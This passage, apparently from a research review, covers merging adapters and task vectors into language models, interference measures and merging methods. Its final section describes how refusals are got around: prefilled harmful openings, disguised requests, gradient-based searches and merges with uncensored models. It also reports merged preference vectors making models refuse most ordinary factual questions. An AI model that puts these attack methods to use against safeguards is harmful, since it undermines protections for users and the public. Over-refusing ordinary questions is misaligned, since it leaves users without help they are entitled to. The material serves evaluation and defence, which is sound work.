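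The 0.1 is easy to misread because the safety adapter did disturb answers to math prompts more than the math adapter did, but in proportion to its larger overall effect there. On these prompts, replacing the math adapter with the safety adapter multiplied the departure from additivity by 2.4, from 0.0023 to 0.0055, and the total movement away from the original model by 2.3, so the ratio between them barely changed. A check over whole reference answers instead of first tokens also found a small difference of 1.9 points on public math problems.

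The pattern on code and instruction prompts appeared in every other setting the team tried. The differences were 9.5 and 10.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B, and 4.9 and 5.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Retraining all the weights of a 0.5-billion-parameter model instead of using LoRA gave differences of 4.4 and 3.0 points, so low rank isn't the cause. There is also no sign, up to 8 billion parameters, that larger models can keep the patches from interfering.

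### Eight predictions made in advance

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict interference for new pairs. Before training adapters for summarization and for translation into French, they wrote down their prediction that both tasks would have high interference with safety and general instructions, low interference with math, and something in between with code.

Comparing each of the four "high" pairs with each of the two "low" pairs gives eight predictions, and all eight held on average across six kinds of prompts. The smallest gap was between safety plus summarization, at 9.4%, and math plus summarization, at 8.5%. The pairs share adapters, so the eight results are not independent. The team's exact test gives p = 0.083, the lowest value the design could produce.

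The results behind this average varied widely by type of prompt. Every comparison matched the prediction on instruction, safety and summarization prompts, but only half did on code prompts and three of eight on math prompts, which is no better than guessing. The middle group was also hard to place, since the high pairs exceeded the code pairs in only five of eight comparisons. It therefore seems feasible to rank behaviors roughly by how much they tend to interact, but an operator can't use that ranking to predict how two patches will behave on a particular kind of request.

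None of this measures whether the model with a safety adapter refuses what it should. Zhu and colleagues used safety training data to make the adapter but didn't test for harmful compliance or over-refusal, so R may be large even when refusals are intact, or small even when they have weakened.

### How a prompt template changes the result

Fine-tuning data usually wraps the user's request in a fixed template with a standard introduction and labels. To test whether the template matters, the team presented 60 code prompts from public benchmarks in three formats. They again compared code plus safety with code plus math.

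| Format of the same 60 prompts | Difference in R, in points |
|---|---|
| Plain | 6.9 |
| Alpaca template, used to train the adapters | 0.3 |
| ChatML template, not used to train them | 12.5 |

The training template almost eliminated the difference. The team had predicted that the other template would do the same, and it did the opposite.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a follow-up by the first author, attributes the drop in R to its denominator, the movement away from the original model. Inside the training template, both adapters have their full intended effect, and this movement grew about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction did not shrink.

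Zhu and colleagues describe the template as hiding interference. That is fair if users send plain prompts while the operator tests with templated ones. But if every request arrives in the training template, a small ratio is accurate, because the interaction is minor compared with what the patches were trained to do. The ratio doesn't stay small with more patches, however. When Zhu and colleagues merged six task vectors instead of two, the ratio inside the same template rose from 0.003 to 0.82.

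Tests that ran the generated code were inconclusive. The code-plus-safety pair departed from additivity by 4.1 points more than the code-plus-math pair on one programming benchmark and by 0.1 points less on another. The interval for the 4.1-point difference was −2.4 to 12.6, so the test can't distinguish no interference from a serious amount. An operator testing two patches would benefit from including prompts outside the training template and reporting the absolute interaction alongside the ratio.

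### Interactions and side effects

Zhu also followed the interaction through the network by applying the four-term formula to the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. About 70% of the change from layer to layer came from passing on and amplifying the interaction already present, and the rest was new. When Zhu erased the interaction after an early layer, the later layers rebuilt almost all of it, but erasing it near the output lowered R. This kind of interference has no single location that an operator could repair.

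These measurements need high numerical precision because the formula subtracts nearly equal numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, rounding error accounted for 75–90% of the interaction that individual layers appeared to generate.

In the most important experiment, Zhu took merged models whose performance had collapsed and removed the entire interaction between the patches while the models ran, so that the patches' effects on the residual stream added up exactly as predicted. This did not repair the models. In the smaller model, erasing the interaction at the last layer left the coding score unchanged, and in a 7-billion-parameter model it recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

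The damage must therefore have come mainly from the patches' separate effects adding up to more than the model could handle. This matches the earlier case of two patches that each caused a 10-point drop and together caused a 20-point drop. It also means that R is a poor measure of merge quality. In the smaller model, TIES produced the best behavior of the merging methods but also the most measured interference. That reversal didn't recur at 7 billion parameters, but R still didn't separate good methods from bad ones.

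Side effects show up when a patch runs alone, so thorough control tests on each patch can give an operator early warning that the combined side effects of several will be too large. But interactions like the one in the two-weight example appear only when both patches are present, so single-patch tests can't rule them out.

### Predicting interference from the weights

Testing every pair of patches on every kind of prompt is slow, so it would be convenient to predict trouble from the patch files alone. Researchers have mostly tried three measures:

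- **Cosine similarity** compares the directions of the two patches. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite.
- **Sign conflict** is the share of weights that one patch raises and the other lowers.
- **Subspace overlap** compares the strongest input or output directions of the two patches, found by singular value decomposition.

The two-weight example defeats cosine similarity and sign conflict, which are both zero. The patches' input directions don't overlap either.

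Two patches can be orthogonal and still interfere, even in the linearized model. Patch 2 leaves the outputs on task 1 unchanged if τ₂·g(x) = 0 for every input x from task 1, but cosine similarity depends on τ₂·τ₁. After a single small training step, τ₁ is a weighted sum of the gradients g(x) over the training examples, so τ₂·τ₁ is a weighted sum of the values τ₂·g(x). Orthogonality requires only that this sum be zero, so patch 2 could raise some outputs and lower others and still be orthogonal to patch 1. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat orthogonality as a clue to disentanglement and not its direct cause, although they report that encouraging orthogonal structure during fine-tuning improves merged models.

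*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that would matter for safety: merging a refusal adapter with a math adapter weakens refusals, even though the two adapters are nearly orthogonal. The reported numbers come from a simulator and pilot runs, so the case illustrates the concern but provides little evidence of how common it is.

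Most of the evidence comes from merging experiments, which measure how much performance the merged model loses. That loss includes side effects as well as interactions. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on eight language tasks and merged all 28 pairs with five methods. Cosine similarity, sign conflict and two measures of differences in magnitude did not correlate significantly with the loss under any method. The distance between the two models' hidden states (their activations on the same inputs) correlated significantly with the loss under four of the five.

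This is weaker evidence against the weight measures than it sounds. With 28 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.37 to be significant, so the test would miss a modest relationship. WNLI, a small pronoun puzzle task, had both the most unusual hidden states and the worst losses when Cao and colleagues merged all eight models, and it may account for much of the positive result.

But other results also suggest that cosine similarity predicts interference poorly. Zhu found that its rank correlation with measured interference was only 0.25 across nine new pairs, compared with about 0.65 for the size of the interaction in the residual stream. Even the higher correlation isn't statistically significant with so few pairs, and measuring the interaction requires running the merged model, so it hardly counts as a prediction.

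*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tried to exploit geometry instead of only measuring it. It merged question-answering adapters by plain averaging and by averaging their directions and sizes separately. The results were practically identical on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the paper concludes that geometry in weight space isn't the main cause of interference. But the merged models answered only about 0.5% and 1.2% of the questions correctly, which left almost no room for one method to beat the other.

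In the largest test, which used images, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, merged 190 pairs of CLIP models and combined 28 measures into one score for each merging method. On pairs that included a task not used to fit the score, its correlation with the merged model's accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the method and model. A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy.

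Most of that came from measures that need data. Removing the gradient measures, which use ten examples per task, lowered the average correlation by 0.15 in one CLIP version and 0.13 in the other. Removing the five measures of task-vector geometry, including cosine similarity, lowered it by about 0.01. The remaining measures may capture some of the same information, so the small drop doesn't necessarily mean that geometry is irrelevant.

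Subspace overlap helped somewhat more. Pairs whose strongest input directions overlapped tended to merge better, though designers of adapters often assume the reverse. *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026) treats overlap as interference and reports that overlap grows with LoRA rank under ordinary training but stays nearly flat when training keeps adapters orthogonal. Both views could be right in their own settings. Two image tasks that use the same features may help each other, whereas two patches that need opposite changes to the same feature would conflict. An overlap score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

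### Whether one test per patch is enough

A vendor would prefer to test each patch once and certify it for use with any other. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this could work. The researchers trained 639 small adapters, each correcting one factual error in Llama-3.2-3B, and repeatedly merged each with random others. Some corrections survived nearly every merge, while others rarely survived. The most robust ones survived about equally well whether their partners were robust or fragile.

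An adapter's size and largest singular value barely predicted whether it survived (rank correlations of 0.10 and 0.09). The original model's closeness to the right answer was a better predictor, and corrections lasted when the model was already close. If behavior patches work similarly, a patch that moves a model toward something it almost does already would be safer to combine than one that forces a large change.

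Zhou and colleagues dispute that mergeability is a property of a single model, because in their experiments it depended on the partner and on the merging method. The two teams studied very different things, and an adapter for one fact can clash with another adapter on only a few inputs. For broad behaviors, measurements by Zhu and colleagues suggest that the partner matters, since on code prompts the same code adapter interacted more than three times as strongly with the safety adapter as with the math adapter. A vendor could still use single-patch tests to reject fragile patches and gradient measures to decide which pairs to examine first, but each combination that reaches users needs its own test.

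## Combining several patches in one model

The simplest way to combine several patches in one model is to add them and scale the sum:

θ_new = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

### Plain addition

Ilharco and colleagues combined task vectors for the eight image tasks they also used for negation. They tried every possible subset and divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone, so a score of 100% means that merging lost no accuracy. Pairs of vectors averaged 98.9%, and the best model with all eight averaged 91.2%.

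Adding task vectors together reduces accuracy more in smaller models. When Yadav and colleagues added the vectors for the same eight tasks, the largest CLIP model kept about 90% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each task, while the smallest kept only 77%.

Image classification is also a forgiving test, because CLIP picks its answer from a list of labels for a single task. When it classifies a traffic sign, it can't answer with the name of a car. A chatbot has no such list, so nothing outside the weights stops a patch meant to reduce flattery from changing the answer to a medical question.

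### TIES: trimming and choosing signs

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, trace the losses to two causes. Fine-tuning changes many weights that hardly matter for its own task, and these changes can obscure another patch's important ones. Two patches may also push the same weight in opposite directions and partly cancel. Their method has three steps:

1. Trim each patch to its largest entries, by default the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
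2. For each weight, add the remaining entries of all the patches and note the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have this sign, ignoring zeros and entries with the opposite sign.

The operator then multiplies the result by λ as usual. In the example below, two patches change three weights, and trimming drops only the smallest entry of each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
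| Patch A | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Patch B | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Plain sum | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A, trimmed | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0 |
| B, trimmed | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chosen sign | + | + | none |
| TIES | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

TIES keeps the largest entry of each patch at full size, whereas plain addition shrinks both. But TIES discards A's change to weight 2 and B's change to weight 1. It also discards both patches' changes to weight 3, the only weight they change in the same direction.

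In eleven small add-on modules for a 3-billion-parameter language model, trimming all but the largest 20% of entries preserved average performance. Reversing the signs of the largest entries ruined the modules, while reversing the signs of the smaller ones had little effect.

The table compares average scores after merging seven language tasks or eight image tasks, with λ tuned on held-out data.

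| Model | Specialists | Plain addition | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, language | 82.8 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large, language | 88.8 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | 90.5 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images | 94.2 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

With tuned settings, TIES scored highest in every comparison but closed only a small part of the gap to the specialist models. With default settings, it did worse than plain addition on T5-base (69.7 against 73.2). Both methods lost almost no performance when merging two tasks and lost more with each added task, although TIES declined more slowly.

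Much of the remaining loss seems to come from choosing the wrong signs. On the eleven add-on modules, TIES averaged 66.4, while the specialists averaged 71.4. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the TIES average rose to 72.0. This fix isn't practical, because anyone who has trained such a model no longer needs to merge.

When behavior patches conflict, the sign rule favors the larger total change, regardless of which change matters more to the operator. Patches that make large changes will therefore tend to override those that make small ones.

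### DARE: dropping entries at random

DARE, which Bhardwaj and colleagues used in their LoRA experiments with RESTA, thins out patches without looking at the size of their entries. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry to zero with probability p and divide the survivors by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries survive, each ten times as large as before. An entry δ therefore keeps its average value:

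(1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = δ

A layer's output also keeps its average value, but any single draw will miss it by some amount. If the patch adds a sum of terms δⱼxⱼ to an output, the variance that dropping introduces is

p/(1 − p) × Σ(δⱼxⱼ)²

The factor in front is 9 for p = 0.9 and 99 for p = 0.99. The error stays small relative to the patch's effect only if that effect is the sum of many small terms and isn't dominated by a few entries.

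This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, who could drop 90% of the entries with little loss in ordinary fine-tuned models, where most changes were below 0.002. They could drop more in larger models, up to 99% in one with 70 billion weights. DARE failed on models given further broad training, where changes reached about 0.03. The rescaling is essential, since dropping 30% or 40% of the entries without it noticeably hurt performance.

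Yu and colleagues hoped that thinning would also reduce interference. After dropping 90% of each of two patches, only about 1% of the weights receive a change from both. But the thinned patches still add up to A + B on average, so within a layer, merging with DARE is plain addition plus random noise. Patches can also interfere without changing any of the same weights, as the two-weight example in the previous section showed. DARE may help more when combined with TIES, because thinning leaves fewer sign conflicts to resolve.

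### Taking one patch back out

Plain addition lets each patch be removed separately, an advantage that benchmark scores don't measure. Subtracting the scaled task vector λτ₂ from the merged weights leaves, apart from rounding, exactly the model with all the other patches.

TIES loses this property. In the example, subtracting patch B from the merged change (0.9, 0.4, 0) leaves (1.2, 0, −0.1), which is very different from patch A. To remove B, the operator has to merge the remaining patches into the base model again, which may restore entries of A that TIES had dropped in favor of B's. The remaining patches then need new tests. DARE is easier to undo, but only if the operator stored the thinned patches, since a new random draw would give different ones.

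### Projecting patches away from each other

Some methods try to stop each patch from acting on the inputs that trigger the others. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, does this separately for each weight matrix. The method finds the 16 input directions to which each patch responds most strongly. For patch i, it then collects the directions of all the other patches and removes the part of the patch that responds to them:

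Δᵢ → Δᵢ(I − UUᵀ)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the other patches' directions. The merged model adds up the projected patches at full strength.

Suppose patches A and B both change the same output, A by multiplying the input by the row (5, 0) and B by multiplying it by (3, 4). Among inputs of length 1, A responds most to (1, 0) and B to (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of each row that lies along the other original row changes A's row to (3.2, −2.4) and B's to (0, 4).

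| Patches in use | Change for (1, 0) | Change for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5 | 3 |
| B alone | 3 | 5 |
| Plain sum | 8 | 8 |
| Both projected | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Only B projected | 5 | 6.2 |

An operator would want a change of 5 in both columns. Plain addition overshoots because each patch also acts on the other's input. Projection prevents this but reduces each patch to 64% of its strength, because the part it removes also contributed to the patch's intended effect.

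*Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) proves that removing the overlap between two directions requires changing at least one of them. If both have length 1 and their overlap is γ, in a measure that reflects their effect on behavior, at least one must change by at least √(1 + γ) − 1 of its length. For an overlap of 0.6, that is about 26%.

On image tasks, the gain in accuracy justified the method's drawbacks. When Xia merged eight specialists into a mid-sized CLIP model, average accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 75.2% for plain addition and 77.6% for TIES. The method also beat both in a larger and a smaller version of the model. Other methods that work with directions instead of single entries came within about three points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the details of this one.

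Projecting patches one at a time, each away from those already merged, is much worse. With eight directions per patch, average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 69.6%. The first task in the order kept 99.6% accuracy and the last only 36.1%. The bottom row of the small example shows the cause, which is that A was never projected away from B and so still disturbs B's input. An operator who installs patches over several months would naturally work this way, but should recompute the whole merge each time.

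The method failed on language. With eight versions of RoBERTa-large, an older text-classification model, it averaged 31.4, while plain addition with λ = 0.2 averaged 59.7. Part of the gap comes from scaling, since plain addition at full strength averaged only 39.8. The language patches overlapped slightly less than the image patches, so greater overlap can't explain the failure.

Xia suggests, without testing it, that the removed directions carry something every language task needs. Keeping the shared part and projecting only the remainder raised the score to 69.5, which is consistent with this idea. Two safety patches could easily share such a direction, for example one the model uses to recognize harmful requests.

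*PACT* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction with a protected subspace for each task. Ham and colleagues applied a weak version to output directions when they merged a customer's adapter with a safety adapter.

### Merging public language models

The specialist models in these experiments each learned a clearly separate task. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, instead merged fine-tuned models that happened to be publicly available. For each of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, they took twelve fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets of them with six methods, and tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks.

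Only plain addition reliably beat the base model, generally by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model's scores, partly because Hitit and colleagues kept only the top 10% of entries and multiplied the result by 0.1, which leaves little of any patch. The benchmarks measured general ability and did not test whether each version kept its specialty. The study is therefore better evidence that merging can be harmless than that it preserves the patches an operator installed.

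### Four adapters on Llama 3.1

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, measured the damage that merging adapters does to abilities the model already had. They merged four public LoRA adapters, for math, code, general language tasks and medicine, into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, and tested the result on GSM8K for math word problems, HumanEval for programming, and MATH-500 for harder math.

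| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Addition at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Addition at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |

Adding the adapters at full strength lowered the GSM8K score by about ten points and the HumanEval score by about eighteen. DARE did hardly better, as expected, since it amounts to plain addition with noise. Half strength restored GSM8K almost completely but left HumanEval 6.7 points below the original model. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, so this gap could be due to chance.

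The recovery on GSM8K may be partly luck too. At λ = 0.3, which keeps the model even closer to the original, the score was only 67.5%.

Aharon and colleagues also ran the adapters one at a time, which most merging studies don't do. On GSM8K, the math adapter alone lowered the score by 4.7 points, the general-language adapter by 5.3 and the code adapter by 2.2, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes sum to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly the loss from the full merge. The match is partly luck, since each score has an error of more than a point and the code adapter's score comes from a later run. Still, it agrees with Zhu's finding that merged models fail mainly because the patches' separate side effects add up.

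This pattern doesn't always hold. On Mistral-7B, a math adapter raised the score by 2.9 points and a general-language adapter lowered it by 13.3, so adding the two effects would give a loss of 10.4. The merged model lost only 5.1.

These single-adapter results also make half strength look better than it is. No adapter clearly helped on GSM8K, so an operator could have restored the score equally well by removing all four. The code adapter even lowered the programming score by 3.0 points. The largest gain from any adapter was 2.6 points on a test of truthfulness, but the experiment didn't run that test on the merged models. It therefore shows how to limit damage, but not whether half-strength patches still have their intended effects.

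A search for the best strength of each adapter supports the same point. It set the math adapter to −0.5, subtracting part of a patch the operator had meant to add, and this improved the GSM8K score over the full-strength merge.

Aharon and colleagues also tested projection, which removes from each adapter the output directions of the adapters merged before it. In a rerun, projection scored 63.5% on GSM8K, compared with 61.5% for plain addition, and both scored 47.6% on HumanEval. Halving the strength improved both scores far more.

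### One defective adapter

Aharon and colleagues rejected two other adapters before settling on these four. One, advertised for code, was so close to zero that it did nothing. The other's public page listed it for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file gave Llama 3 as the base model.

| Adapters merged | GSM8K loss, in points |
|---|---|
| The four accepted adapters | 9.2 |
| Those four and the near-zero adapter | 9.6 |
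| Those four and the Llama 3 adapter | 32.7 |
| Both rejected adapters in place of the code and medical ones | 21.7 |

Swapping in the rejected pair more than doubled the loss. One of the pair has no effect, so the Llama 3 adapter must account for most of the increase. Adding it to the full set more than tripled the loss.

The researchers blame the mismatched base. That is plausible but not certain, because that adapter was also nearly three times as large as the biggest accepted one, and the comparison doesn't include a run on Llama 3 itself, where the adapter might have done just as much harm.

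A quick behavioral check would have missed the problem, which was detectable only from the recorded base model. On ten short prompts, the Llama 3 adapter changed the model's predictions by an amount within the range of the accepted adapters.

Such mismatches are common. Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 adapters from search results for Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, and checked whether each was made for the exact base model and changed it by more than a minimal amount. Only six passed both checks. Most of the others were made for a different version of the model and may work well on that version. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) describes poor documentation in public collections as an obstacle to choosing which adapters to merge.

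### Two safety patches on Gemma

Math and code adapters are only stand-ins for behavior patches. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) combined two safety-related changes. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, to grade how harmful medical prompts are on a scale from 0 to 3, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two copies with equal weights.

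| Gemma-3-1B | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading only | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal only | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Averaged | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE, then TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merge preserved refusal but not grading. A fourth method, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line, gave nearly the same results as ordinary averaging. The two task vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so an operator relying on that measure would not have expected them to interfere with each other.

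Choudhary and colleagues attribute this result to the vectors' difference in size. The refusal vector was four to five times as large as the grading vector in every layer, and TIES kept the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of the cases where the two signs conflicted.

The imbalance could come from the training data, which had 262,000 examples for refusal and about 9,000 for grading. The researchers therefore retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges.

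| Merges with equal data | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Averaged | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE, then TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

Averaging and TIES still destroyed the grading. DARE followed by TIES recovered some of it but lost the effect of the other patch, leaving a refusal rate of 29.2%, practically the same as the original model's. Choudhary and colleagues read this run as support for their explanation because outcomes moved when the large changes shrank. The run could equally count against that explanation, since three of the four methods did no better at grading. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the two original vectors to the same size before merging, as Zhu and colleagues did with their adapters, would settle the question,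 but they leave this to future work.

A simpler explanation is equally plausible. Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so a score below 1% means that the model usually wasn't giving a grade at all. The original model scored 0.3% for the same reason. The grading model refused almost no attacks and no harmless requests, probably because it answered nearly everything with a grade.

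If so, each patch had learned its own kind of reply to any prompt that looked dangerous, and no merged model could give both replies to the same prompt. The merged models may still distinguish degrees of harm without outputting them in the required form. Averaging also halves the grading patch, and the experiment doesn't include that patch alone at half strength, so the grading might have failed even without the other patch.

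### Preference vectors with adjustable strengths

The most encouraging results come from patches that share a base model, a training method and a common format. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, started from pairs of replies in which people had marked the more helpful one. They trained one copy of the model with DPO to prefer the helpful replies and another, with the labels swapped, to prefer the unhelpful ones. The preference vector is the difference between the two copies:

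φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

They made a harmlessness vector in the same way, then added both to the base model, each with its own coefficient:

θ_new = θ_base + η₁φ_helpful + η₂φ_harmless

Here η (eta) has the same role as λ. As Liang and colleagues raised each coefficient from −1 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness and harmlessness rose smoothly, and scores on a general-knowledge test held steady within a reasonable range of strengths. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40, depending on the model, which they take as a sign that the goals partly agree. Varying the coefficients in finer steps did reveal mild trade-offs.

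Training the bad copy appears to help. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the harmlessness score was 3.25 with the full vectors and 1.27 with only the changes toward good behavior. But the good and bad changes point in roughly opposite directions, with cosines between −0.47 and −0.71. If the two are equally long, the full vector, which is their difference, is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either one. Some of the gain may come from making a larger change to the model, which the researchers could have checked by raising the coefficient of the shorter vector.

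The main test of modularity was adding two more vectors to Llama-3.2-3B, one for supportive replies in counseling conversations and one for honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge. Separate scoring models rated each quality. Their scales are arbitrary, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Vectors added | Helpful | Harmless | Counseling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
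| Helpful, harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two and counseling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Those two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, every score was better than the base model's. Because the vectors are simply added, the table also shows the effect of removing the last one. Subtracting the counseling vector from the four-vector model gives the second-to-last row, where honesty returns to 0.35 and counseling to −2.60.

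The interference formula from the previous section separates side effects from interactions. For harmlessness, it gives 2.67 − 2.91 − 3.37 + 3.59 = −0.02, so the small losses from the counseling and honesty vectors add together. For helpfulness, it gives 1.01 − 1.04 − 2.27 + 1.39 = −0.91. The honesty vector raised helpfulness by 0.88 without the counseling vector but did not raise it when the counseling vector was present. An operator who tested the honesty patch without the counseling patch would therefore have expected a benefit that the combination did not provide. The loss of coherence from combining three training-free patches was similarly unexpected.

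The training method also affects how the combined vectors change a model's behavior. Liang and colleagues repeated the procedure with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model against an automatic score. All three models scored higher on harmlessness with the combined PPO vectors than with the DPO vectors. But when GPT-4o judged the replies to 817 ordinary factual questions, it found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 69.8% of them with the PPO vectors, compared with 10.1% with the DPO vectors. Mistral-7B refused 82.5% with PPO and 26.3% with DPO.

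Liang and colleagues leave open how to choose the coefficients. Their default of 1 for every vector worked well with two vectors. Testing five values of each coefficient requires 25 models for two vectors and 625 for four.

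## Whether a patch holds under attack and after the model changes

Developers usually test a safety patch with a fixed list of harmful prompts on the model they have just patched, but attackers can keep trying new wordings until one works. After the test, customers may also fine-tune the model, operators may compress it to save memory, and vendors may replace it with a new version.

### Why refusals can pass a fixed test and fail an adaptive attack

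A fixed test gives every model the same prompts. Some are disguised, as in WildJailbreak, but they aren't tailored to a particular model. An adaptive attack uses the model's responses to choose the next attempt, for example by searching for wording that makes a harmful answer more likely. Repeated attempts also help an attacker, even without adaptation. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

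*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains why refusals can be so easy to get around. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that opening largely determined the rest. When the researchers made Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

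Safety training can produce excellent scores on fixed prompts by changing only the first few tokens of a model's replies. The researchers compared the chat models with their base versions and found most of the difference in those tokens. When a reply already began with part of a harmful answer, the success rate of attacks on the chat models rose from near zero to over 50%.

Ordinary training doesn't correct this weakness. People who write example replies rarely write ones that start to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. Adapters trained on refusals, such as those of Mou and colleagues, could easily have the same weakness.

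These experiments used Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. Newer training methods affect text further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.

### SkillSafe-Bench

Merging adds another risk, because a model that contributes a skill can also contribute unsafe behavior. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues used fixed prompts to measure safety and found that naively merging other models into an aligned one makes it less safe. Ma, Shi and colleagues built SkillSafe-Bench in *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) to test whether merged models that pass fixed-prompt tests also withstand attacks.

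They merged Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with either a harmless math adapter or an "uncensored" version of the same model, modified to remove its refusals. Using four merging methods at five strengths, they produced 120 merged models. They tested each one on the same 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed that it was.

The choice of merging method hardly affected the fixed-test results. At full strength, the uncensored model raised attack success from 19.5% to about 61% on Qwen and from 17% to about 54% on Llama. The math adapter appeared to make both models safer, lowering the rates to around 10% and 8%, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of the drop to how the classifiers scored copyright requests. Mistral already complied with 48% of the requests, and even the math adapter raised that rate to 65%.

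Qwen and Llama with the math adapter thus looked about equally safe. The researchers then attacked them on a random sample of 50 requests. One attack puts each request into several publicly known disguises and keeps the reply that refuses least. It succeeded 66–76% of the time on the Qwen merges and 22–24% on the Llama merges. An adaptive attack, which uses the model's gradients to search for effective wording, succeeded within 500 steps on 20 of the 50 requests (40%) for Qwen and 6 (12%) for Llama.

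The researchers repeated the disguise attack on three more models, each merged with a math adapter. The table adds Qwen2.5-7B for comparison.

| Base model | Fixed prompts, unmerged | Fixed prompts, merged | Disguises, unmerged | Disguises, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

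Gemma had the best score on fixed prompts, but disguised requests succeeded against its merged version 60% of the time. Merging didn't cause this, since the unmerged Gemma did slightly worse. The smaller Qwen also had the weakness before merging. Only the larger Qwen got noticeably worse after merging, by eight requests out of 50, which could be chance. An operator who tested only the merged models would probably blame the merge for a weakness the base model already had.

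The disguise attack isn't strictly adaptive, because it uses the same disguises on every model. One disguise alone broke the smaller merged Qwen 74% of the time, so a fixed test with better disguises would have caught much of the problem with far less compute than a gradient search. Gradient search is still needed, because Phi-4-mini resisted the disguises but a 100-step search broke its merged version 32% of the time, compared with 4% for Gemma's. Ma and colleagues warn against ranking these models by the gradient search, which worked unevenly across model families at 100 steps.

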